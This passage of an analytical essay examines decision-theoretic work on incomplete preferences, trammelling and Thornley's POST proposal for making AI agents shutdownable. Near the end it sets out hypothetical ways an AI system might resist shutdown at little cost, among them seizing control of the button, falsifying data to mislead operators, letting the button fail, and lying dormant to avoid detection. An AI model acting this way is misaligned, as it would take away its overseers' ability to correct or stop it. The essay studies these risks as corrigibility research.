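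4. Then Y is comparable with X, so it belongs to the same class. But X is at least as good as everything in its class, which is a contradiction.

For example, Global-DSM could exclude (1, 10) only if the agent had seen something better, such as (1, 11), but no better prospect exists. Global-DSM therefore permits any of the three best prospects, whatever the agent discovers.

By Corollary 2, which rests on the same assumptions, an agent with n class-optimal prospects available may choose between at least n prospects. If the agent can have (1, 10), (2, 10) or (3, 4), and has never seen a prospect of type 3 with more than four coins, it may take any of the three.

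The corollary also covers ties. If type 1 came with either ten gold coins or ten silver coins, and the agent valued these equally, both options would be class-optimal. The agent could choose either, but only because it is indifferent between them.

### What the theorem bounds

Choice stays open between at least as many prospects as there are classes. Petersen describes the number of classes as a maximum instead, saying that trammelling is "bounded above by the number of comparability classes". Taken literally, this would mean that an agent with more classes could be trammelled more, but each extra class with a best member raises the guaranteed minimum number of prospects.

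In the coins example, the theorem guarantees an open choice for only three of the 300 pairs of prospects with different types. Each of the other 297 pairs contains a prospect with fewer than ten coins, and trammelling can close the gap between the two prospects. For example, an agent that turned down (1, 7) for (2, 6) must later refuse to swap (2, 6) for (1, 6), and the same construction works for every pair outside the guarantee. With up to 100 coins, the guarantee would still cover only three pairs out of 30,000.

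A lower bound on open choices implies an upper bound on closed ones. The abstract of an Oxford talk by Petersen (2024) claims an upper bound on how far the rule can make an agent's behaviour "rationalisable by a complete preference relation". The theorem does not quite support this either, because a complete ranking that ties the best prospects for first place also leaves the choice between class-optimal prospects open. The same is true in known trees.

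A class-optimal prospect has no improved version, so we cannot use a slight improvement to distinguish a gap from indifference. We could instead worsen one prospect and offer a fresh choice between (1, 9) and (2, 10). Only an agent with a gap may take (1, 9). But once that agent has seen (1, 10), Global-DSM requires it to take (2, 10), as an indifferent agent would. So the theorem does not guarantee the choices that would reveal a gap.

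Still, the theorem conflicts with one of the critics' predictions. In the pizza example from *Why Not Subagents?*, pepperoni and mushroom form one class and anchovy forms another. John and David's contract leaves them with a full ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. An agent using Global-DSM that has turned down pepperoni for anchovy must refuse to swap the anchovy for mushroom, so it acts as though it preferred anchovy to mushroom. But it may always choose either pepperoni or anchovy, so the rule doesn't push it towards preferring pepperoni to anchovy.

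Petersen calls the theorem "Proposition 10" in the discussion, although the post has only nine propositions. The number comes from an earlier edition of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which had an extra Proposition 8, on opportunism when awareness grows. Petersen later removed it and renumbered the rest, but didn't update this reference. The current edition still includes the claim that the agent is opportunistic in this setting, but not as a theorem.

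### When coins can outweigh the type

The agent in the coins example would not give up one coin of type 1 for ten coins of type 2. Suppose instead that five extra coins are enough to outweigh any difference in type. The agent then prefers one prospect to another if the first has more coins of the same type, or at least five more coins of any type. These preferences are still transitive.

The agent prefers (2, 9) to both (1, 3) and (2, 4), but has a gap between (1, 3) and (2, 4). Comparability is therefore not transitive, and the prospects do not divide into classes, because (2, 9) would have to share a class with two prospects that cannot share one with each other. Petersen notes that transitive comparability is not in general equivalent to transitive preference.

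Proposition 9 does not apply to this agent, although Proposition 8 still guarantees an open choice among the three prospects with ten coins, since nothing beats them. But the best prospect of a type is no longer guaranteed to stay open. Suppose type 2 never comes with more than four coins. The agent chooses (1, 8) over (3, 9) and can then swap (1, 8) for (2, 4). It has no preference between these two, but it must refuse the swap because (3, 9) beats (2, 4) and does not beat (1, 8). The earlier option of (3, 9) thus closes the gap between (1, 8) and (2, 4), the best prospect of type 2.

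We can see how demanding separate classes are by representing the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes as the dominant approach to incomplete preferences. The agent likes X at least as much as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as high a value. The coins example needs only three functions, each of which counts the coins and adds a bonus to one of the three types. A bonus of five gives us the agent for whom five coins outweigh the type, while a bonus of ten gives us separate classes, because no prospect has ten more coins than another. If the number of coins were unlimited, no fixed bonus would be large enough, and the set would need functions with ever larger bonuses.

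The apples and pears from earlier also fail the condition. In the two-round case, the agent does not rank three apples and a pear against one apple and four pears, but it prefers three apples and four pears to both. For any two totals, some larger total is better than both, so if comparability were transitive, the agent's preferences would be complete.

If the agent can have at most four of each fruit, there are 25 possible totals and 100 pairs of totals that it does not rank. Four apples and four pears beats every other total, so neither Proposition 8 nor Proposition 9 guarantees an open choice for any of these pairs. Still, the choice between four apples with three pears and three apples with four pears always stays open. Only four apples and four pears beats either of them, and it beats both, so the agent can never have seen a total that beats just one. The gaps in the other 99 pairs can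 close.

*Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello 2020) uses a weaker notion than a class, the maximal domain, which helps explain why the proof fails here. A maximal domain is a set of mutually comparable alternatives that cannot be enlarged without losing this property. Every alternative belongs to at least one maximal domain, whether or not comparability is transitive. If a maximal domain has a best member, nothing outside the domain can beat it, because anything that did would be comparable with everything in the domain and so would belong to it. The best member of a maximal domain is therefore always safe under Global-DSM. But maximal domains can overlap, and for the apples and pears they all have the same best member. When comparability is transitive, maximal domains cannot overlap, so each class adds its own prospect to the count.

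### Classes without a best member, and best members out of reach

Even when comparability is transitive, a class contributes to the guarantee only if it has a best member. If type 3 can always come with one more coin, no prospect of type 3 is class-optimal, and the guarantee covers only (1, 10) and (2, 10). If no type has a limit on its coins, the guarantee covers nothing. Even a type with a limit can lack a best member, because if it can come with any amount of gold less than a kilogram, a slightly larger amount is always possible.

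Step 2 of the proof assumes that every class has a best member. In the earlier edition, Petersen explicitly allowed the set of prospects, P, and its classes to be uncountable, and he later dropped those words. The assumption holds if P is finite, but finite trees are not enough to guarantee it, because the theorem covers every way the agent's awareness might grow.

The guarantee is also of little use if the best prospects never become available. If no offer ever exceeds seven coins, for example, the theorem doesn't apply to any choice the agent makes. The definition of Global-DSM still implies a weaker claim, that when the best prospects the agent has seen so far of two types are both available, it may choose either. This claim doesn't require a limit on coins, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay free to choose either prospect in a particular pair. An agent that is free to choose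 either (1, 7) or (2, 7) today can lose that freedom after it sees (1, 8) and misses the chance to get it.

At the other extreme, suppose the agent has seen all 30 prospects and then has to choose between two of different types. If neither has ten coins, the agent has seen something better than each, so it may take either. This covers 243 of the 300 pairs. The choice is also open in the three pairs where both prospects have ten coins, which makes 246 open pairs and 54 closed ones. But an agent that can always keep what it holds will by then have a prospect with ten coins and refuse anything less, so its only open choices are those the theorem guarantees.

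The strength of the guarantee also depends on how many prospects the agent can rank. If all prospects are comparable, the agent's preferences are complete and there is only one class, so the theorem guarantees only that at least one prospect stays open, which is trivial. If every prospect is in a class by itself, every choice stays open permanently, but only because the agent has no strict preferences. An agent that cares about many differences within each class has more goals to pursue, but the guarantee covers a smaller share of its preferential gaps.

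### Which preferences have this structure

The main philosophical argument for gaps doesn't establish separate classes. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, considers careers as different as accounting and skydiving. Her small-improvement argument concludes that one such career can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other, and she proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". Whether we call this relation comparability doesn't matter for the theorem, because two careers are incomparable in Petersen's sense if a person weakly prefers neither to the other. A slightly higher salary may not settle the choice for someone torn between the two careers, but separate classes require that no salary would settle it, however high.

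Most everyday cases seem to fail this test. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks. She cannot decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, and being offered five matchsticks instead of four does not settle it. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. She would also prefer getting four matchsticks for free both to what she has and to the original trade, so comparability is not transitive for her.

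Lederman thinks many people are in Mira's position when they choose between colleges, careers or houses. A person may be unable to rank a large house with a long commute against a cramped one near work, but would prefer a large house near work to either. Whenever a gap comes from trading off several goods, an option with more of every good is likely to be comparable with both options. It is enough that the agent has preferences about such an option, even if it is never offered.

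*Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* comes closer to what the theorem needs. It considers versions of the argument in which the improvement is huge and finds that they seem more promising, but it does not settle whether options can be strictly incomparable. For instance, someone might have two classes of options because they hold that no amount of artistic contemplation is better or worse than any amount of base pleasure.

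This view differs from the idea that one good always wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports James Griffin's notion of trumping, on which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. A person who would not give up a friendship for any sum of money may think of friendship this way, which gives a complete ranking with friendship on top. The friendship and the money fall into separate classes only if the person is also unwilling to say that keeping the friendship is better.

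Gaps may also lack sharp boundaries. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some comparisons it relies on may be indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether nine coins of one type are better than three of another, it is also indeterminate whether the types form separate classes and whether Petersen's theorem applies.

Hajek and Rabinowicz propose that commensurability comes in degrees. The larger the share of permissible orderings that rank A above B, the closer A is to being better than B, and if the share is close to one, A is "almost better". Of the three utility functions with a bonus of ten, two rank (1, 9) above (2, 1), but only one ranks (1, 1) above (2, 9). Global-DSM treats both pairs simply as gaps. Changing the rule to require the agent to take an almost better option would be risky, because this relation can be cyclic, and a forcing money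 pump exploits a cycle of required choices.

Separate classes are also hard to reconcile with types that change gradually from one to another. Gorno and Rivello report a theorem by Schmeidler (1971) that any preference on a connected space must be complete if it includes at least one strict preference and satisfies some seemingly innocuous continuity conditions. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two separate closed parts.

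Continuity here means that the alternatives at least as good as a given one form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. Each comparability class is the union of two such sets, so it is closed. A connected space cannot be divided into two or more separate closed parts if the number of parts is finite, so continuity rules out having just a few classes. Suppose an accounting job could turn into a skydiving job by gradual changes in its duties. If the possible jobs formed just two or three comparability classes, the person's preferences would have to jump somewhere along the way.

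This argument does not apply when there are infinitely many classes. If the type is a date or a length of time, it can vary smoothly even though each value has its own class, and an agent can prefer more coins for each date or length without a jump in its preferences. A designer could also deliberately give an agent this structure, as in Thornley's proposal for trajectories of different lengths.

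## A better outcome reached through an incomparable one

The last of the six problems changes one prospect in the single-souring tree. The agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then keep B or swap B for A+. It prefers A+ to A and cannot compare B with either. The agent risks ending with A when it could have had A+. Decision theorists call this problem the single-sweetening money pump, a slightly misleading name because nobody takes anything from the agent.

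Wentworth and Lorell's pizza trades in *Why Not Subagents?* have the same structure, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+. Their case against gaps rests on that example, so a rule meant to preserve gaps has to handle this tree.

### How different rules handle the tree

Whether the agent misses A+ depends on how it chooses between options it does not rank. The table gives the possible results under four rules, with the single-souring tree for comparison.

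| Rule | Results when the second offer is A+ | Results when the second offer is A− |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | A | A |
| Judge each choice alone | A, B or A+ | A, B or A− |
| Never settle for less than an option already turned down | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| DSM | B or A+ | A or B |

An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers refuses B and so is never offered A+. Wentworth once suggested this policy, and Thornley pointed out that it protects the agent from the soured option but makes it miss the sweetened one. An agent that judges each choice alone and tosses a fair coin each time ends with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A+ a quarter of the time.

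Under DSM, the agent compares all three plans at the start. The plan to keep A is not strongly maximal, because another plan leads to A+. The other two plans are strongly maximal, and both begin with the swap to B. Once the agent holds B, it may keep it or go on to A+. Condition (b), the tie-breaker based on earlier choice sets, has no effect here, and any rule that applies maximality to whole plans gives the same result. The agent only has to foresee that it can have A+, unlike in the souring tree, where it has to remember that it could have had A.

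Thornley's answer to Wentworth and Lorell, which he calls the Caprice Rule, works in the same way. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. This rule implies his earlier policy of never settling for less than an option already turned down, as well as a forward-looking policy of never settling for less than an option the agent will be able to have later. The earlier policy is enough for the souring tree, but the sweetening tree needs the forward-looking one.

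Under either rule, an agent that knows the tree would gain nothing from the contract that John and David sign. The contract helps them by replacing some of their mushroom with pepperoni, but this agent never ends with mushroom. The agent also remains free to choose either pepperoni or anchovy, whereas the contract ranks one above the other.

### When the agent cannot see the second offer

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. In the pizza example, when someone offers John and David anchovy, they do not know whether they will be able to trade it for pepperoni.

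Thornley replied by adding a chance event. Suppose the offer of A+ comes with probability one half, and the agent would accept it with probability p. Swapping A for B gives the agent A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. If it prefers this gamble to A, it swaps, and if it prefers A, it does not. If it has no preference, it may do either, and keeping A does not pass up a sure gain, because swapping might have left it with B.

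The agent therefore has to swap only under fairly special conditions. Even if the offer of A+ were 99 percent likely, an agent with a set of utility functions might be free to keep A, because B's utility could be so low on one of them that a 1 percent chance of being left with B outweighs a small improvement from A to A+. If A+ were much better than A, the agent might have to swap.

A myopic agent may miss A+ without ever learning that it was available. Thornley argues that such a loss puts no pressure on the agent to change its preferences. Someone with foresight who designs or trains the agent could still want to complete its preferences in advance, but Thornley shows that this does not always help. Suppose the agent will face one of two trees, each with probability one half. In one, choosing B leads on to A+ and choosing A is final. In the other, choosing A leads on to B+ and choosing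 B is final. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A commitment to A or to B changes nothing. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a commitment to B reduces the risk, but only to 0.4. An agent that could see the whole tree would reduce it to zero and would not need the commitment.

### The compulsory first swap

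A commenter on Petersen's post raised a different objection, accepting that a foresighted agent will end with A+ or B but questioning what it has to do to get there. Suppose a shutdown button is unpressed in A and A+ and pressed in B. People who want to use gaps for safety hope the agent will try to improve its situation only on its own side of the gap, without trying to cross it or to stop others from moving it across. In this tree, an agent that does not want to miss A+ has to cross the gap. It reliably swaps A for B, although it does not prefer B, and so it acts to influence whether the button is pressed.

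The commenter imagines, for example, an agent that stays inactive for a while to avoid detection, after arranging to start up again in better circumstances. An agent that refuses this route passes up a sure gain, but the commenter argues that an agent that takes it behaves just like a group of subagents that have agreed to cooperate. The commenter also expects a foresighted agent that keeps passing up such gains to notice this and modify itself.

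Petersen replied that DSM permits the agent to end with either A+ or B, and that neither is worse than the other. The agent therefore has no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

This is right about where the agent ends up, but the objection was about the first move, which is mandatory. The commenter made this point in response, and Petersen's own account of probability seems to support it. He argues that an agent does not mind shifting probability between permissible prospects, but would dislike shifting it from a permissible prospect to an impermissible one. A is impermissible in this tree, so the agent has a reason to move away from it, and can do so only through B.

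None of this amounts to trammelling in Petersen's sense, because A was never permissible. The agent also hasn't come to prefer B to A, since it could take either in a final choice between the two. The difficulty is that the preferential gap between A and B can persist without stopping the agent from moving from one to the other.

A tie-breaking rule does not help much. Thornley mentions one on which the agent keeps what it has whenever that is permissible. In the sweetening tree, this rule does not apply to the first choice, because A is not permissible. It does apply after the swap, so the agent presses the button and leaves it pressed. The commenter considers an agent that favours whichever final outcome is on the same side of the gap as its starting point. This agent would go from A through B to A+. More generally, it would do whatever led to the best outcome it could foresee with the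 button unpressed, including stopping people from pressing it.

One might instead dispute how the outcomes are described. DSM compares final outcomes, but a final outcome can include how the agent reached it. Suppose the agent treats "A+ after a period with the button pressed" as a separate prospect that it cannot compare with A. Then all three plans are permissible, and it may keep A. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), an online essay, makes the general point that an agent can have preferences over its whole history of states and actions, not only over the state of the world.

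But a designer cannot take such preferences for granted. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to influence the button, and Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to manipulating the button. If that is right, the agent will probably treat A+ as the same outcome however it got there. The tree also assumes that the agent can recover after the button is pressed. If pressing the button shuts the agent down for good, there is no route from B to A+, and the problem does not arise in this form.

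### What the agent's choices would have to reveal

Wentworth had already complained that DSM only moves trammelling to the start. Later in the same discussion, he restated his concern in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences an observer would infer from an agent's choices. Petersen starts with a set of preferences and a rule for choosing well according to them. The resulting choices may reveal different preferences, and for shutdown Wentworth cares about the revealed preferences.

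He describes the behaviour we want. The agent turns down every opportunity it gets to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. It does spend resources on getting better outcomes among those where the button is pressed, and among those where it is not.

No full ranking can produce this behaviour if the opportunities are varied enough. Suppose P+ is better than P, where both are outcomes with the button pressed, and U+ is better than U, where both are outcomes with it unpressed. Each improvement is worth more to the agent than a small fee. An agent with U refuses to pay the fee for P+, and an agent with P refuses to pay it for U+. If the agent had a full ranking, it would follow that:

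- U is at least as good as P+ less the fee, which is better than P;
- P is at least as good as U+ less the fee, which is better than U.

So U would be better than itself. An agent that behaves as we want must therefore have a gap in its revealed preferences. Wentworth asks whether a capable agent using DSM can have such a gap without artificial limits on its abilities or its environment. If trammelling closes the gap, DSM cannot give us shutdownable agents. If it doesn't, he thinks DSM would avoid the main barrier to solving the problem.

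Petersen begins his answer by repeating that a single choice is weak evidence of a preference. He adds that when there are chance events, the choice also depends on the agent's beliefs, so an observer can't work out both the preferences and the beliefs from that choice alone.

Petersen does accept a version of Wentworth's argument. Suppose that no agent with complete preferences and certain other properties is shutdownable, and that an agent needs those other properties to be useful. Then any agent that is both useful and shutdownable must have incomplete preferences, so observing that an agent is both would reveal a gap. Petersen treats this as one test for gaps, but his own theorems use a different test, which is roughly whether several options are permissible.

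In the sweetening tree, an agent can pass Petersen's test and fail Wentworth's. Suppose the swap from A to B costs a small fee, and the agent still prefers A+ less the fee to A. DSM permits two results, A+ less the fee and B less the fee, so the agent passes Petersen's test. But in every run that DSM permits, the agent pays to have the button pressed, which Wentworth wanted it never to do.

Petersen agreed that having several permissible options is not sufficient for shutdownability. He said that an agent under certainty with only preferential gaps and DSM could well choose arbitrarily between having the button pressed and having it unpressed. He had not yet formally described an agent that satisfies both DSM and Thornley's requirements, so he could not say definitely how one would behave. He still thought his results on trammelling were reasons for optimism, because under them the choice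 between the best outcomes of each class stays open.

### What Thornley's proposal adds

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proposes first training the agent to have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. The agent must also satisfy Timestep Dominance, which requires it to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility conditional on shutdown at each possible time, and more conditional on shutdown at some time. Thornley expects this principle to be easier to train once the agent has the gaps, because an agent with no preference between lengths has no reason to give up resources to change their probabilities. He also hypothesizes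 that resisting shutdown always uses up resources that the agent could have spent better however long the trajectory lasts, so that not resisting timestep-dominates resisting. His full proposal uses a more complicated version, Timestep Near-Dominance, together with conditions on how the agent chooses at random. Petersen's theorems cover the gaps and the choice rule, but not these principles or the hypothesis about resources.

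Thornley gives an example in which the agent can leave the button alone or pay to block it:

| Action | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility 3, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Block | utility 0, probability 0.1 | utility 2, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the button because that makes the longer, more rewarding trajectory much more likely. But whenever shutdown comes, leaving the button alone gives one more unit of utility than blocking it, so an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance leaves it alone.

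In a reply to Wentworth, Thornley uses this example to argue that trammelling would not make such an agent resist shutdown. He grants that an agent that avoids money pumps behaves, in each tree, as if it had completed its preferences, with all the maximal options tied for best. But he points out that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and cannot reverse a preference the agent already has, such as the preference for Leave over Block that follows from Timestep Dominance.

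Thornley then considers whether trammelling could undermine this preference indirectly. The agent has a gap between getting 0 and then 2 before shutdown at step 3, and getting 1 before shutdown at step 2. Trammelling might turn this gap into a preference for the longer trajectory, which is one possible result of Block. But the agent would first have to face a choice in which each option leads to one of these trajectories for certain, and later choose between Leave and Block, when two other trajectories are also possible. It would therefore have to give those other two zero probability at first and a positive probability later. This violates the standard principle that agents should update by conditioning on their evidence, and he expects competent agents not to do it by default.

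An agent whose awareness grows does something much like this, because it comes to give some probability to a possibility it had never considered. The argument may therefore be weakest in that setting, where it matters most because it is the only one in which Petersen accepts that gaps close by his own measure. Thornley described his argument as new thinking in which he was not yet confident.

He also left open the possibility that the agent, though it reliably picks B over A− in the single-souring tree, does not show the other usual signs of preferring B. For example, it might not give anything up to make B more likely and A− less likely. If so, trammelling would not affect the part of the agent's behaviour that matters most for shutdown.

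The sweetening tree is a harder test of the hypothesis about costs. If A and A+ are trajectories of the same length, A+ timestep-dominates A, so Timestep Dominance gives the agent the same reason as DSM not to choose A. Thornley's proposal would then not stop the agent from taking the detour through B. He has to hope that manipulating the button never gives the agent access to an improvement like A+.

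Another commenter doubted this and suggested cases where resisting shutdown might cost nothing:

- An AI system that is working on a long-term plan could take some computing power away from planning to seize control of the button. If the quality of the plan makes no difference until well after the first possible shutdown, diverting that power would lose it no utility until after its first opportunity to gain from controlling the button.
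- A system with spare capacity could use its idle time.
- A system could mislead its operators by inventing data, which is often cheaper than collecting it.
- A button might break down unless the system maintains it, so that letting it fail would be cheaper than protecting it.

The commenter also doubted that a learning process, which gives only approximate results, would produce an agent with such preferences. People who seem unable to rank A and B would almost certainly agree to lose a dollar if B happens in exchange for gaining a billion dollars if A happens, if each were equally likely. Thornley's agent has to refuse trades of this kind when they involve the button. The commenter added that the proposal allows an agent to avoid trammelling but does not require it to.

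Thornley argued that Timestep Dominance does not rule out accepting an early loss for a later benefit, as most plans require, because neither accepting the loss nor avoiding it timestep-dominates the other. He was answering a worry, raised in the discussion, that an agent which considered the possibility of dying at every moment on the way to the shops would never go. He agreed that the agent would need further principles to pursue its goals competently, and he had not yet settled what they should be.

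### Later discussion

Wentworth said in his exchange with Thornley that he was reasonably optimistic about overcoming the problems. But he thought a different decision rule would not automatically be enough, and he considered it an open question whether a rule like Thornley's could reliably produce gaps in revealed preferences.

Thornley's proposal is now known as POST, after its condition on gaps, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". He published *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* in 2025. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which concerns evaluations of how AI systems respond to shutdown, cites it and two of his other papers on the subject.

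*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* mentions money pumps in a single sentence. It argues against the claim that useful AI systems will avoid exploitation and must therefore maximise a utility function in a dangerous way. It credits an earlier post with the idea that an agent can avoid being "Dutch-booked", or led into a sure loss, without having preferences over all possible states of the world. The agent only has to refuse any action that would complete such a loss when combined with its earlier actions. The essay does not mention DSM or trammelling, but this rule is close to Thornley's backward-looking policy and has the same limitation. It stops an agent from going from A to B to A−, but it does not stop an agent from keeping A and missing A+, because that agent has not completed a loss.

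*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, does not discuss DSM, trammelling or money pumps. Thorstad's objection to POST is that it makes agents less useful. He discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train agents in simple grid worlds to collect coins. Some of these worlds contain a button that extends the game. The training rewards agents for collecting as many coins as they can in whatever time they have, and for what Cullen and colleagues call neutrality, which is the entropy of the distribution over trajectory lengths:

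Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l)

An agent that always chooses the same length scores 0 on neutrality, and one that chooses between two lengths with equal probability scores 1. A high score is a stricter requirement than DSM, which permits an agent to choose the same length every time. Neutrality measures a pattern of behaviour, which is closer to what Wentworth asked for.

An agent could choose randomly between lengths and still pay to change the length. Thornley also hypothesizes that this is unlikely, since people who choose arbitrarily between two options are usually unwilling to pay to swap one for the other, and he expects the same of artificial agents.

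Thorstad's example is a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent will often learn to press the button because it can then collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad concludes that the loss in performance can be arbitrarily large. He notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem, and suggests that developers should establish how serious the danger of shutdown resistance is before they accept this loss.

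An agent with a preferential gap between games of different lengths loses nothing by its own preferences when it ends the game after two steps. It can therefore be invulnerable in Petersen's sense and still collect only a small fraction of the coins its designers hoped for. Petersen suggests that avoiding foreseeable losses is relevant to whether an agent is capable, but he measures losses by the agent's own preferences. The gaps that would make an agent safe to shut down also remove some of its designers' goals from those preferences.
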